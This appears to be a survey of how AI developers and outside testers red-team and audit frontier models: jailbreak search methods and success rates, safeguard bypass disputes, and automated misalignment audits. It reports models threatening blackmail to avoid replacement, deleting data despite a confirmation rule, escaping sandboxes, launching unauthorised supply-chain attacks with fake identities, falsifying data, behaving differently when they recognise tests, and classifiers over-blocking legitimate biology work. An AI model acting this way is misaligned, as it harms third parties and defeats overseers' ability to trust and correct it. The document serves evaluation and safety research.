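Judging whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous still takes a specialist, as it did in 2023. But an attacker model could search for ways past a classifier, so that people would only need to examine the few answers that got through.

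Chemical and biological safeguards also affect legitimate users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, and that Anthropic answers them with Opus 5 instead. A classifier this broad probably catches more attacks than a narrow one would, but also blocks many harmless requests.

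### Cyber safeguards before and after release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its public bug bounty had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, according to alphasignalai's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*. Anthropic concluded in the system card that breaking the model's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Within about a day of Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he described as the model's hidden instructions, and the next day he posted screenshots of it complying with high-risk requests. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a claim of this type, which Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes can be hard to settle from screenshots, because an answer may look dangerous without giving any of the help the safeguards were meant to prevent.

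A jailbreak technique also prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that both models returned by 1 July and that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier is a useful repair, but this block rate, like Meta's retesting of old prompts on Llama 2, measures resistance only to a known technique.

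Anthropic tested the robustness of Opus 5's cyber safeguards both internally and with outside testers. The safeguards follow the same policy as Fable 5's, except that they let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. They still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers than to defenders. Robustness tests have to account for such policy changes, because an answer that counted as a failure for Fable 5 may be allowed for Opus 5.

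In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for Opus 5.5. The company had temporarily given the model a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce the classifiers' false alarms. The finding doesn't rule out many less serious jailbreaks, and its strength depends on how hard people looked.

Anthropic then reduced the number of blocked requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. That could be true if most of the requests no longer blocked are harmless, but the number of blocks alone can't confirm it. The UK government's AI Security Institute and two other outside groups, METR and Frontier Design, tested the underlying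 model before release.

### Ordinary harmful requests

Most people who ask Claude for something harmful do not use an adaptive attacker, and Anthropic tests this kind of request separately. In a single-turn test, a grader scores the answer to one request. Anthropic also uses a set of harmless requests to check for needless refusals, as it did with Claude 3. The headings in the Opus 5 card use "automated" for chemical and biological evaluations and for behavioural audits, but not for these tests.

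The single-turn tests fit best at level 2, because a single request can't be adapted to the model's answer. The multi-turn tests are harder to place. They fit level 2 if the user's turns follow a script, but level 4 if a model writes them in response to Claude.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5 still gave harmless answers to single requests at a high rate, and was among the recent models least likely to refuse harmless requests. In longer conversations it behaved much like Opus 4.8, though it tended to give too much detail in some conversations about reducing harm. Its answers were somewhat better on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to each conversation, than when developers connect to the model directly without such instructions.

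Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 improved in longer conversations about biological weapons but did worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. A single overall rate would hide these changes. On single requests, Opus 5.5 was slightly less likely than Opus 5 to give a harmless answer, mainly on requests about illegal drugs.

### An independent test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

An outside study from June 2026 is a useful check, because its author chose the attacks and used the models as any customer could. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful goals in 55 subcategories. A revised edition added Fable 5.1 some months later and used a larger panel of judges. Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used four families of automated attack:

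- TAP is the branching search that Google had also used on Gemini.
- PAIR, which Meta's automation for Llama 3 resembled, ran for up to 12 rounds in each of 8 parallel conversations.
- PAP rewrites the request once, using methods of persuasion such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback from the target.
- H4RM3L disguises the request in six fixed ways, such as encoding it or setting it in a role-play.

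The first two are at level 4 and the other two at level 3. The attacker was an open-weight model with its refusals removed so that it would write attacks. An automated scorer flagged apparent successes, and five judge models from different companies then reviewed them. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four judges agreed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
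| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| TAP and PAP combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The models resisted most attacks, but Franco obtained 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, with no human expert involved. Adaptive attacks worked best and usually succeeded within one or two revisions. Fixed disguises almost never worked, so a test that used only those would have made the models look nearly immune.

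The rates are based on different definitions of an "attempt". For TAP, an attempt is a whole search for one goal, and in the method's usual form, Franco's settings would allow up to 24 prompts per search. For H4RM3L, each of the six disguises counts as a separate attempt. This doesn't change the ranking, because the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 can account for at most about 1% of the goals. PAIR's lower rates don't show that it is a weaker method, because its tests covered fewer goals than the TAP tests, and the one on Fable 5 reached only 27 of the 55 subcategories.

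Much of Fable 5's better TAP result came from not answering. It replied to 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among only the prompts that the models answered, Franco found that TAP's success rate was 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Not answering still prevents a harmful answer, but it also frustrates legitimate users. Fable 5.1 replied to 76.4% of attempts and did worse overall, so Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 is equally robust with far fewer blocks deserves an outside test.

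Persuasion, which rewrote a request once without feedback, worked almost as often against Fable 5.1 as a full search did and accounted for nearly half of the model's confirmed failures. It succeeded 45.6% of the time in the psychological manipulation subcategory. Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model in the study, was the least resistant. However, Franco had changed the attacker between rounds, and a stronger attacker could explain some of the decline in resistance from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

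The models' weaknesses also varied by subject. TAP succeeded on 18.6% of the child-safety goals against Opus 4.8, more than twice its average against that model. TAP and PAP combined succeeded on about 5% of those goals against each of the two Fable models. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation. A developer choosing between these models would learn more from results on the risks that matter to its users than from the overall rate.

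The panel made the results more credible by removing many false successes. The judges confirmed only 15.5% of the PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8 that the first scorer flagged. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% of all the flagged answers as harmful, while the other four judges rated between 58.3% and 66.5% as harmful. If Gemini did not rate an answer as harmful, the attack counted only when all four other judges did. But the judges saw only flagged answers, so they could not recover successes that the first scorer missed.

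Franco's findings don't contradict Anthropic's report that it found no critical jailbreak in Opus 5.5, because Franco did not test that model. The study also counts harmful answers of every kind, from harassment to malware, whereas a critical jailbreak would presumably have to unlock something much more dangerous. None of the 55 subcategories specifically covers chemical or biological weapons, so the study offers little evidence about the classifiers Anthropic relies on in that area.

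## Automated audits for misaligned behaviour, 2025 to 2026

Every attack in Franco's study starts with a harmful request. A model that works as an agent can also do harm that nobody requested, such as by deleting files to finish a job sooner, lying about its work or getting around a restriction. Researchers call this misaligned behaviour because it departs from what the model's developer or user intended. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center looked for something similar in GPT-4, with people setting up each task. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 included a staged scenario in which the model read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and the model often threatened to reveal the affair.

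People can write a few test scenarios by hand, but serious misconduct may appear only once in thousands of conversations. Behavioural audits therefore use one model to stage scenarios for another, and a grader scores the second model's conduct for signs of misalignment.

### How an audit works

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic published in 2025, follows the usual procedure. It gives separate models the roles of auditor, target and grader.

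1. A person writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to create. An invented example is to employ the target in a company's accounts department, let it discover that its manager is falsifying invoices, and see what it does.
2. The auditor turns the seed into a scene. It writes the target's background instructions and the user's first message.
3. The target answers or tries to use a tool, for instance to send an email. The auditor makes up the tool's response, so no email leaves the simulation.
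4. The auditor reads what the target did and continues the scene. It can also return to an earlier point and try something else.
5. The grader reads the transcript and scores it against a list of behaviours, such as deceiving the user or resisting shutdown.
6. People read some of the transcripts to check the scores and to look for conduct that the list doesn't cover.

This kind of audit is level 4 on the five-level scale, because the auditor adapts to the target's answers. The auditor often just gives the target an opportunity to misbehave, whereas a jailbreak attacker pushes it towards one forbidden answer.

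Anthropic runs a larger audit of this kind on its own models. The July 2026 audit of Claude Opus 5 used about 1,600 scenarios, most of them handwritten, and ran each one twice. A single session could contain dozens of conversations, because the auditor could rewind or start again. Some scenarios were attempts at misuse, some gave the model a chance to misbehave unprompted, and some were ordinary work with a simulated user. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 and a Mythos model acted as auditors, and Mythos 5 graded the results. As with Google's attackers, all the models came from one family, so the grader may share some of the target's blind spots.

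Anthropic tried to make the scenarios realistic. In some sessions, the target used real tools on an isolated computer, with a simple desktop or a coding environment that could include copies of Anthropic's own code. Another 163 scenarios began with real sessions that offered a particularly good opportunity to undermine Anthropic or its safety work.

The grader scored nearly every transcript on several dozen behaviours, whether or not they were relevant. A conversation about personal finance, for example, received a score for political propaganda. This makes the averages hard to interpret on their own. If only 64 of the 3,200 sessions gave a model an opportunity for a certain behaviour, and it scored the maximum of 10 in those sessions and zero in the rest, its average would be only 0.2 even though it misbehaved at every opportunity. Anthropic therefore considers the scores useful mainly for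 comparing models tested on the same scenarios.

### Audit results for Claude

Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour was similar to that of Opus 4.5. The newer model was better at hiding sabotage when a test called for it, and more inclined to take risky actions on a computer without permission. Anthropic judged that neither change affected its decision to release the model.

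Opus 5 had better overall audit scores than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic described it as its most aligned model to date on this measure. It cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison and was less reckless with tools, but it ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5. In one session, the model received a reminder that deleting data required the user's confirmation in the current turn. It quoted the reminder in its private reasoning, decided that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough, and deleted 120 jobs. Audits are good at finding this kind of failure, since a tester would have to read the reasoning as well as the result to see that the model had noticed the rule.

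Anthropic also ran about 1,000 sessions with its safeguards switched on. When the safeguards detect certain risky requests, they pass the conversation to the older Opus 4.8. The combined system scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on several behaviours, because Opus 4.8 is less aligned. Anthropic still believes the combination is safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of giving dangerous help. At such low scores, the audit mostly measures a model's willingness to do something harmful rather than the damage that would follow.

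In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects to treating the model with the highest audit scores as the most aligned. He accepts that the behaviours Anthropic tests for have improved for practical purposes, but thinks Anthropic takes the metrics too literally. He quotes a critic who warns that a company which optimises a measure of alignment can come to mistake it for alignment. Anthropic says that, except where it notes otherwise, its alignment tests don't reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs from training. That helps against simple memorisation, but Anthropic still chooses what to measure and then works to improve the results.

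### What the audit missed

Anthropic used several other methods on Opus 5, and some of the findings would have been hard to predict from the audit scores. It monitored the model's use inside the company and found attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. An early version of the model, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. If audit sessions resembled ordinary use and an event occurred once in 10,000 sessions, 3,200 sessions would have only a 27% chance of including it. Audits raise that chance by creating situations that might prompt such behaviour, but someone has to think of those situations first.

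Anthropic also had models summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the end of Opus 5's training. The clearest problem was overconfidence. When given a visual puzzle about a folded cube, the model guessed the answer because the puzzle looked familiar, then presented an analysis it had not done. People who tried the model before release also complained about confident claims that it later retracted. In the audit, however, Opus 5 did at least as well as recent models on nearly every measure of misleading users. These results are compatible because the audit compares models with one another, and all of them may be overconfident.

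Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts for the alignment assessment of Opus 5, and experts read hundreds of them by hand. Anthropic also used Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the assessment with internal discussions. Its review described the draft as honest but identified two gaps: the audit barely covered cases in which Opus 5 directs other agents, and the draft understated how often Opus 5 retracted confident claims. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable and revised the draft. An outside reviewer would be more independent but would probably have less access to internal discussions.

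Anthropic used an interpretability tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions, and found things that do not appear in any transcript. In an expense-checking task whose prompt never mentioned grading, the descriptions suggested that Opus 5 was thinking about what a grader would want. In other cases, the model internally represented the user as having agreed to a destructive action when the user had not. Most of these findings concern an early version of the model and come from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, so they show that such cases occur but not how often. The descriptions are also a model's interpretation and may be wrong.

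In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A misconfiguration had left an outside test environment connected to the internet. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such disclosures. Its estimate for Opus 5.5 three weeks later was also "low".

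Anthropic has since reported a test of whether its models will leave a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. It weakened the sandbox in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That is a large improvement in about five months. However, this is a known type of failure, and Anthropic had every reason to train against it after the summer.

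### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack without being told to. In such an attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI based the test on incidents in which models had attacked real open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the findings.

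Astra's task was a difficult hacking challenge. Previous attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident, so the model had a reason to look elsewhere and an apparent opportunity to do so. Other language models simulated every tool, so Astra could not reach any real network or project. The simulation used an internal version of Inspect Petri, which adapts Petri to AISI's testing software.

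When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the scope of the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious contributions to software projects, created fake identities to deceive developers, and made some honest contributions first to earn their trust. When AISI changed the instructions to exclude internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500, which suggests that Astra usually took the lack of a rule as permission. But instructions in real work are often incomplete, and in the two remaining cases Astra broke a fairly clear rule.

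In a subset of runs likely to produce such attacks, Astra considered the limits of its task every time. It often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated messages (27%). Occasionally it did so after recognising in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

AISI published a further report on 28 September. According to Help Net Security, its main result was that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The 29.2% and the earlier 12% should not be combined or treated as a trend, because the runs may have differed in their scenarios or in what counted as an attack. The comparison between models is more useful. Astra's greater ability could explain part of its lead, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. Ability probably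 doesn't explain all of it, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models. However, neither of the older models ever asked for permission.

This casts some doubt on OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, though OpenAI had good evidence for it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and added a second, easier target that the model had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while Astra never did. AISI's set-up was similar, with a nearly impossible task and a forbidden way round it, but Astra's record there was clearly imperfect. OpenAI warns that its own result covers only two planted services and does not show that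 Astra would respect every boundary.

AISI also placed Astra in a simulated AI company, watched for sabotage of safety research, and found none. AISI notes that both tests cover a narrow range of bad behaviour.

### Replaying past work

OpenAI's largest comparison of Sol and Astra measures ordinary conduct and is not an audit in this sense, because nobody tries to provoke misconduct. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and kept each conversation up to the last step. Sol and Astra each wrote a new final turn. A model simulated any tool responses, and another labelled the conduct for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 4. Because the tasks are fixed, the comparison is closest to level 2 on the five-level scale.

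Level 3 flags mark behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at that level or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which marks actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra also had fewer minor flags overall, although it searched for credentials more often than Sol.

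In replays of ordinary coding tasks, 0.063% led to serious flags for Astra, which suggests that serious misconduct is rare in normal work at OpenAI. That rate is weak evidence of what the model does when a task is nearly impossible and the internet seems to be open by mistake, because few of the 54,218 tasks are likely to resemble that situation. The 12% from AISI's audit has the opposite limitation and can't be used to estimate how often Astra attacks anyone in normal use. A replay also tests only the final turn, after a conversation that another model may have written, so it would miss misconduct that builds up over a long session.

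### When the model recognises the test

The main objection to all these tests is that a model may behave differently if it knows it is being tested. Anthropic had already reported in the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes told the auditor it suspected a test. The Astra card gives figures on this from OpenAI's own tests and from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days.

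Apollo used six environments. In one, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), whereas Sol had done so in 36% (36 of 100). Astra falsified nothing in a further 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or failed to correct them.

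Astra often remarked on being tested, which makes these rates much less reassuring than they would otherwise be. The table shows how often several models did this in their reasoning. The testers used different scenarios and detection methods, so only figures from the same test are comparable.

| Test | Model | Runs mentioning a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, "xhigh" reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
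| Apollo, "xhigh" reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's replay of coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI's replay of coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| AISI, sabotage of safety research | Claude Opus 5 | 9.8% |

Apollo concluded that, with so much recognition and so little time, low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the model recognises the test in a share *a* of the runs and always behaves well in those, and misbehaves at a rate *m* in the rest. The tester then observes

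observed rate = (1 − a) × m.

With an observed rate of 0.17%, *m* is 0.34% if the model recognises the test in half the runs, which is still low, but 17% if it recognises the test in 99% of them. The estimate of *m* therefore depends on how often the model notices a test without mentioning it, which auditors cannot determine by reading its reasoning.

AISI's work on Opus 5 suggests that the gap could be large. Opus 5 mentioned a possible test in only 9.8% of runs, mainly because AISI had made its environments more realistic. But when AISI showed it pairs of sessions and asked which was real, it chose correctly 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic repeats AISI's caution that good results may not represent how the model behaves in real use. A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so the 95% is better read as a measure of what Opus 5 can do than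 as an estimate of *a*.

A model may also attack targets because it correctly believes they are fake and nobody will get hurt, in which case AISI's 12% would overstate the danger. AISI accepts this possibility and was running further experiments when OpenAI published the card. It also points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside permitted bounds. A model that believes it is in a simulation may therefore still cause real harm.

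OpenAI offers several replies to the concern that Astra behaves well because it recognises tests. It built some of its alignment tests after Astra's training had finished, so the model could not have learned them. When it excluded every replayed task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. A grader model asked to tell replayed sessions from the originals mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. OpenAI separately counts cases in which a model's good conduct seems to follow from its reasoning about being watched. This count is less dependable for Astra, because OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it.

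To try to account for models recognising tests without saying so, Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested and reran behavioural audits. This method does not rely on what the model writes, but it requires finding the right representations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk is low but still lists as a limitation that recognition may be more common than the company believes.

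Opus 5 said it suspected a test less often than other recent Claude models did, for reasons Anthropic could not identify. The later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said so more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, Help Net Security reports. The company says it also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research. Transcripts of real work are probably the least affected by this problem, since there is no test to recognise. Even there, Anthropic's monitoring caught Opus 5 using a forbidden command to open a web page, and the interpretability tool suggested that the model was considering how a grader would see it.

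## OpenAI from o3 to GPT-5.6: expert testers beside automated jailbreak searches

The audits of GPT-6 Astra tested for harm that nobody had requested, but most of OpenAI's red teaming since 2025 concerns people who seek harmful help, especially with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In 2025 OpenAI relied mainly on specialists to attack its models and safeguards in these areas. By July 2026 it was also running very large automated searches for universal jailbreaks, but the UK's AISI could still find new ones within hours.

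### o3 and o4-mini: reusing human attacks

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason before answering, in April 2025. Their system card (OpenAI, 2025) reports two jailbreak tests, both at level 2 on the five-level scale. The first reused prompts from human red teaming, and the second used StrongReject, an academic set of common attacks. o3 avoided unsafe answers 100% of the time on the first and 97% on the second, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

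Outside testers also attacked the new models directly. They used images to try to get unsafe answers from several anonymous models at once, then picked the least safe answer. They generally judged o3 and o4-mini safer than o1, and all three safer than GPT-4o. This method ranks the models but doesn't measure how often each one fails.

OpenAI added a monitor that detects dangerous requests related to biological and chemical threats. CADE Project's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that OpenAI's internal red teams spent 1,000 hours identifying unsafe conversations. Nerdschalk's *OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini Models Achieve 98.7% Success Rate* reports that the monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in tests. Both are secondary accounts, and a block rate on test prompts is weak evidence of how well the monitor would stop attackers who adapt their prompts.

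### ChatGPT agent: experts lead

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, can browse the web, run code and read a user's files. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as having "High" biological and chemical capability, meaning that it might help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could, and called the decision precautionary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes four layers of protection:

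1. OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to keep its answers on sensitive biology general.
2. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology.
3. A slower reasoning model reads those conversations and blocks dangerous answers.
4. Automated systems and human reviewers look for users who keep trying, and ban them.

OpenAI recruited 16 experienced red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety to attack these layers. They used an early version of the product and tried to score as highly as possible on a list of information a weapon-maker would need. They made 110 submissions they considered unsafe and flagged another 69 for review, 25 of them because the model had been too cautious. Of these 179, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, so there were probably fewer than 16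 real failures.

The 16 submissions are about 9% of the total, but this isn't an attack success rate because testers chose what to submit, one submission could combine several conversations, and OpenAI does not report how many conversations were unsuccessful.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the same safeguards. It found three weaknesses that defeated some layers but not all. It considered the product more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on one monitor.

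AISI had the most success. It also had the most inside information, since it could read OpenAI's policy text and the monitor's reasoning, which ordinary users can't see. Over four rounds of testing, starting with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give AISI the updated system for further testing.

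OpenAI also used the red teamers to check whether it would catch a persistent attacker. It sent two days of their conversations through its normal enforcement process, and staff banned every active tester's account. This suggests that a real attacker might not get 40 uninterrupted hours, though a determined one could open new accounts.

A separate trial measured whether ChatGPT agent helped novices. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took one-hour quizzes on producing either anthrax or the toxin abrin. On abrin, they averaged 50.5% with the product and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI concluded that the product did not have a large effect, and the results support that conclusion. But OpenAI designed the trial to detect only large effects, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

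Several security firms and OpenAI staff attacked ChatGPT agent with prompt injections. OpenAI did not publish the attacks but reported results on fixed tests that drew on the red teaming. With the visual browser, the model ignored irrelevant instructions 95% of the time. It resisted instructions to fetch and leak private data 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator, an earlier browsing product. These tests did not include the product's other protections.

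The card describes no attacker model for either risk. People wrote the attacks in both red-teaming campaigns, and automated systems screened conversations and graded answers. After release, OpenAI also asked outside researchers, in its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions.

### GPT-5: 400 testers and a million conversations

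Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that over 400 outside testers and experts spent more than 5,000 hours testing GPT-5's main reasoning model. That averages roughly 12 hours each, though some clearly did much more.

| Campaign | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning violent attacks | 25 people with defence, intelligence or policing backgrounds | Testers judged GPT-5 safer than o3 in 65% of blind comparisons |
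| Biological weapons, through the developer interface | 19 people with biology PhDs, about 380 hours | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 with practically useful content |
| Biological safeguards, FAR.AI | 80 hours | Partial weaknesses, and one possible full bypass with much poorer answers |
| Biological weapons, Gray Swan's public platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports |
| Prompt injection, two outside groups | Two weeks | 47 findings, 10 of them notable |
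| 18 areas of harm, Microsoft | More than 70 experts, nearly a million conversations | On par with o3 or better in most critical areas |

The biologists spent about eight hours per possible jailbreak, but about 127 hours per jailbreak that yielded practically useful information. A count of jailbreaks can exaggerate the danger when most of them produce vague or harmless answers. OpenAI believes its monitor would have blocked the three useful jailbreaks.

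Gray Swan's 277 reports correspond to an attack success rate of 0.98%. The rate seems to cover what the model wrote rather than what reached the user, because OpenAI then checked whether its monitor would have intervened. It sorted the reports into six groups and reviewed ten from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI attributes the other two to grading errors. That is a good result, but a sample of 60 could easily miss a jailbreak that evades the monitor one time in fifty.

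AISI found a jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was still patching the jailbreak when it published the card, but argued that an attacker developing it would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account. FAR.AI found no complete bypass that preserved the quality of the answers. AISI had access to prototype safeguards, the biological content policy and the monitor's reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

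GPT-5 also faced far more automated attacks than the ChatGPT agent card describes. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, used its open-source toolkit, PyRIT, to scale its tests up to nearly a million conversations across 18 areas, including malware, weapons, child safety, misinformation and emotional dependency. Microsoft found the model highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks. Longer, tailored attacks sometimes worked but took a lot of effort. Microsoft also found that the model's responses to some people in mental distress could be better. The card gives no success rates for the 18 areas and does not separate the automated results from the experts' findings, so readers can't tell what the automated tests added.

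OpenAI mentions separate automated attacks that test how the model handles prompt injection when its safeguards are removed. For biological weapons, it describes specialists and public contestants in detail but mentions no automated search of its own.

After GPT-5's release, SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it. These claims are consistent with the card, in which OpenAI never said the model was unbreakable, and a jailbreak in one area may have no bearing on biological weapons.

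### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5: cybersecurity becomes a priority

OpenAI's next major concern was cyberattacks. In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, OpenAI attributes much of its approach to the earlier card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. For GPT-5.5, it reused the earlier account of who might attack and how, a two-stage monitor like the one for biology, and a programme that gives verified security professionals fuller access. The GPT-5.5 card's section on testing the cyber safeguards does not repeat any red-teaming figures for GPT-5.3-Codex.

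Outside experts attacked GPT-5.5's biological and cyber safeguards, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. Sustained effort could defeat the model's own refusals in biology. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from these campaigns, but it does not say how many jailbreaks there were, how many testers took part or how long they worked. The result also does not show how hard it would be to find another jailbreak.

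In six hours of expert red teaming, AISI developed a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI's claim that it blocked all verified jailbreaks refers to its external campaigns and does not mean that AISI confirmed a fix for the jailbreak it found.

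OpenAI had also automated more of its routine testing. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it replaced StrongReject with a harder test, based on human red teaming, whose attacks adapt and escalate during a conversation. Another test simulated conversations with users in mental distress that changed in response to the model. GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe answers in 93.7% of its messages about self-harm, down from 97.7% for GPT-5.4. Both tests are probably at level 4. However, the GPT-5.5 card has no section on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

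OpenAI again offered a bounty for biological jailbreaks. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that the company offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer five questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The offer covered only OpenAI's Codex desktop application.

### The 700,000-hour search

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports over 700,000 A100e GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. An A100e GPU-hour is roughly the work one Nvidia A100 chip does in an hour. The total would take one chip about 80 years, or 1,000 chips about a month.

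The search attacked both the model and its safeguards. For Sol and Terra, these included new classifiers that watch the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another system checks it. OpenAI names three search methods:

- Optimisation-based search changes an attack step by step to improve its score.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker by rewarding its successes.
- Test-time search uses extra computing power to try many attacks without retraining the attacker.

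Part of the work reaches level 5 on the scale because it uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not say in the card how it divided the hours among the methods, or whether those hours include training the attackers.

OpenAI focused on universal jailbreaks because it expects a serious cyberattack to require the model's help over dozens or hundreds of steps, and finding a new jailbreak for each step would be slow and expensive. It therefore judged the jailbreaks it found by how many tasks they let an attacker complete on CyberGym, a benchmark of tasks involving software vulnerabilities. These attacks are also easier to grade than those in biology, since a program can usually check whether a hacking task has succeeded.

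OpenAI published results for the best jailbreak it found:

| Test | CyberGym tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without a jailbreak or blocking | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards on, before repairs | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards on, after repairs | 0% |

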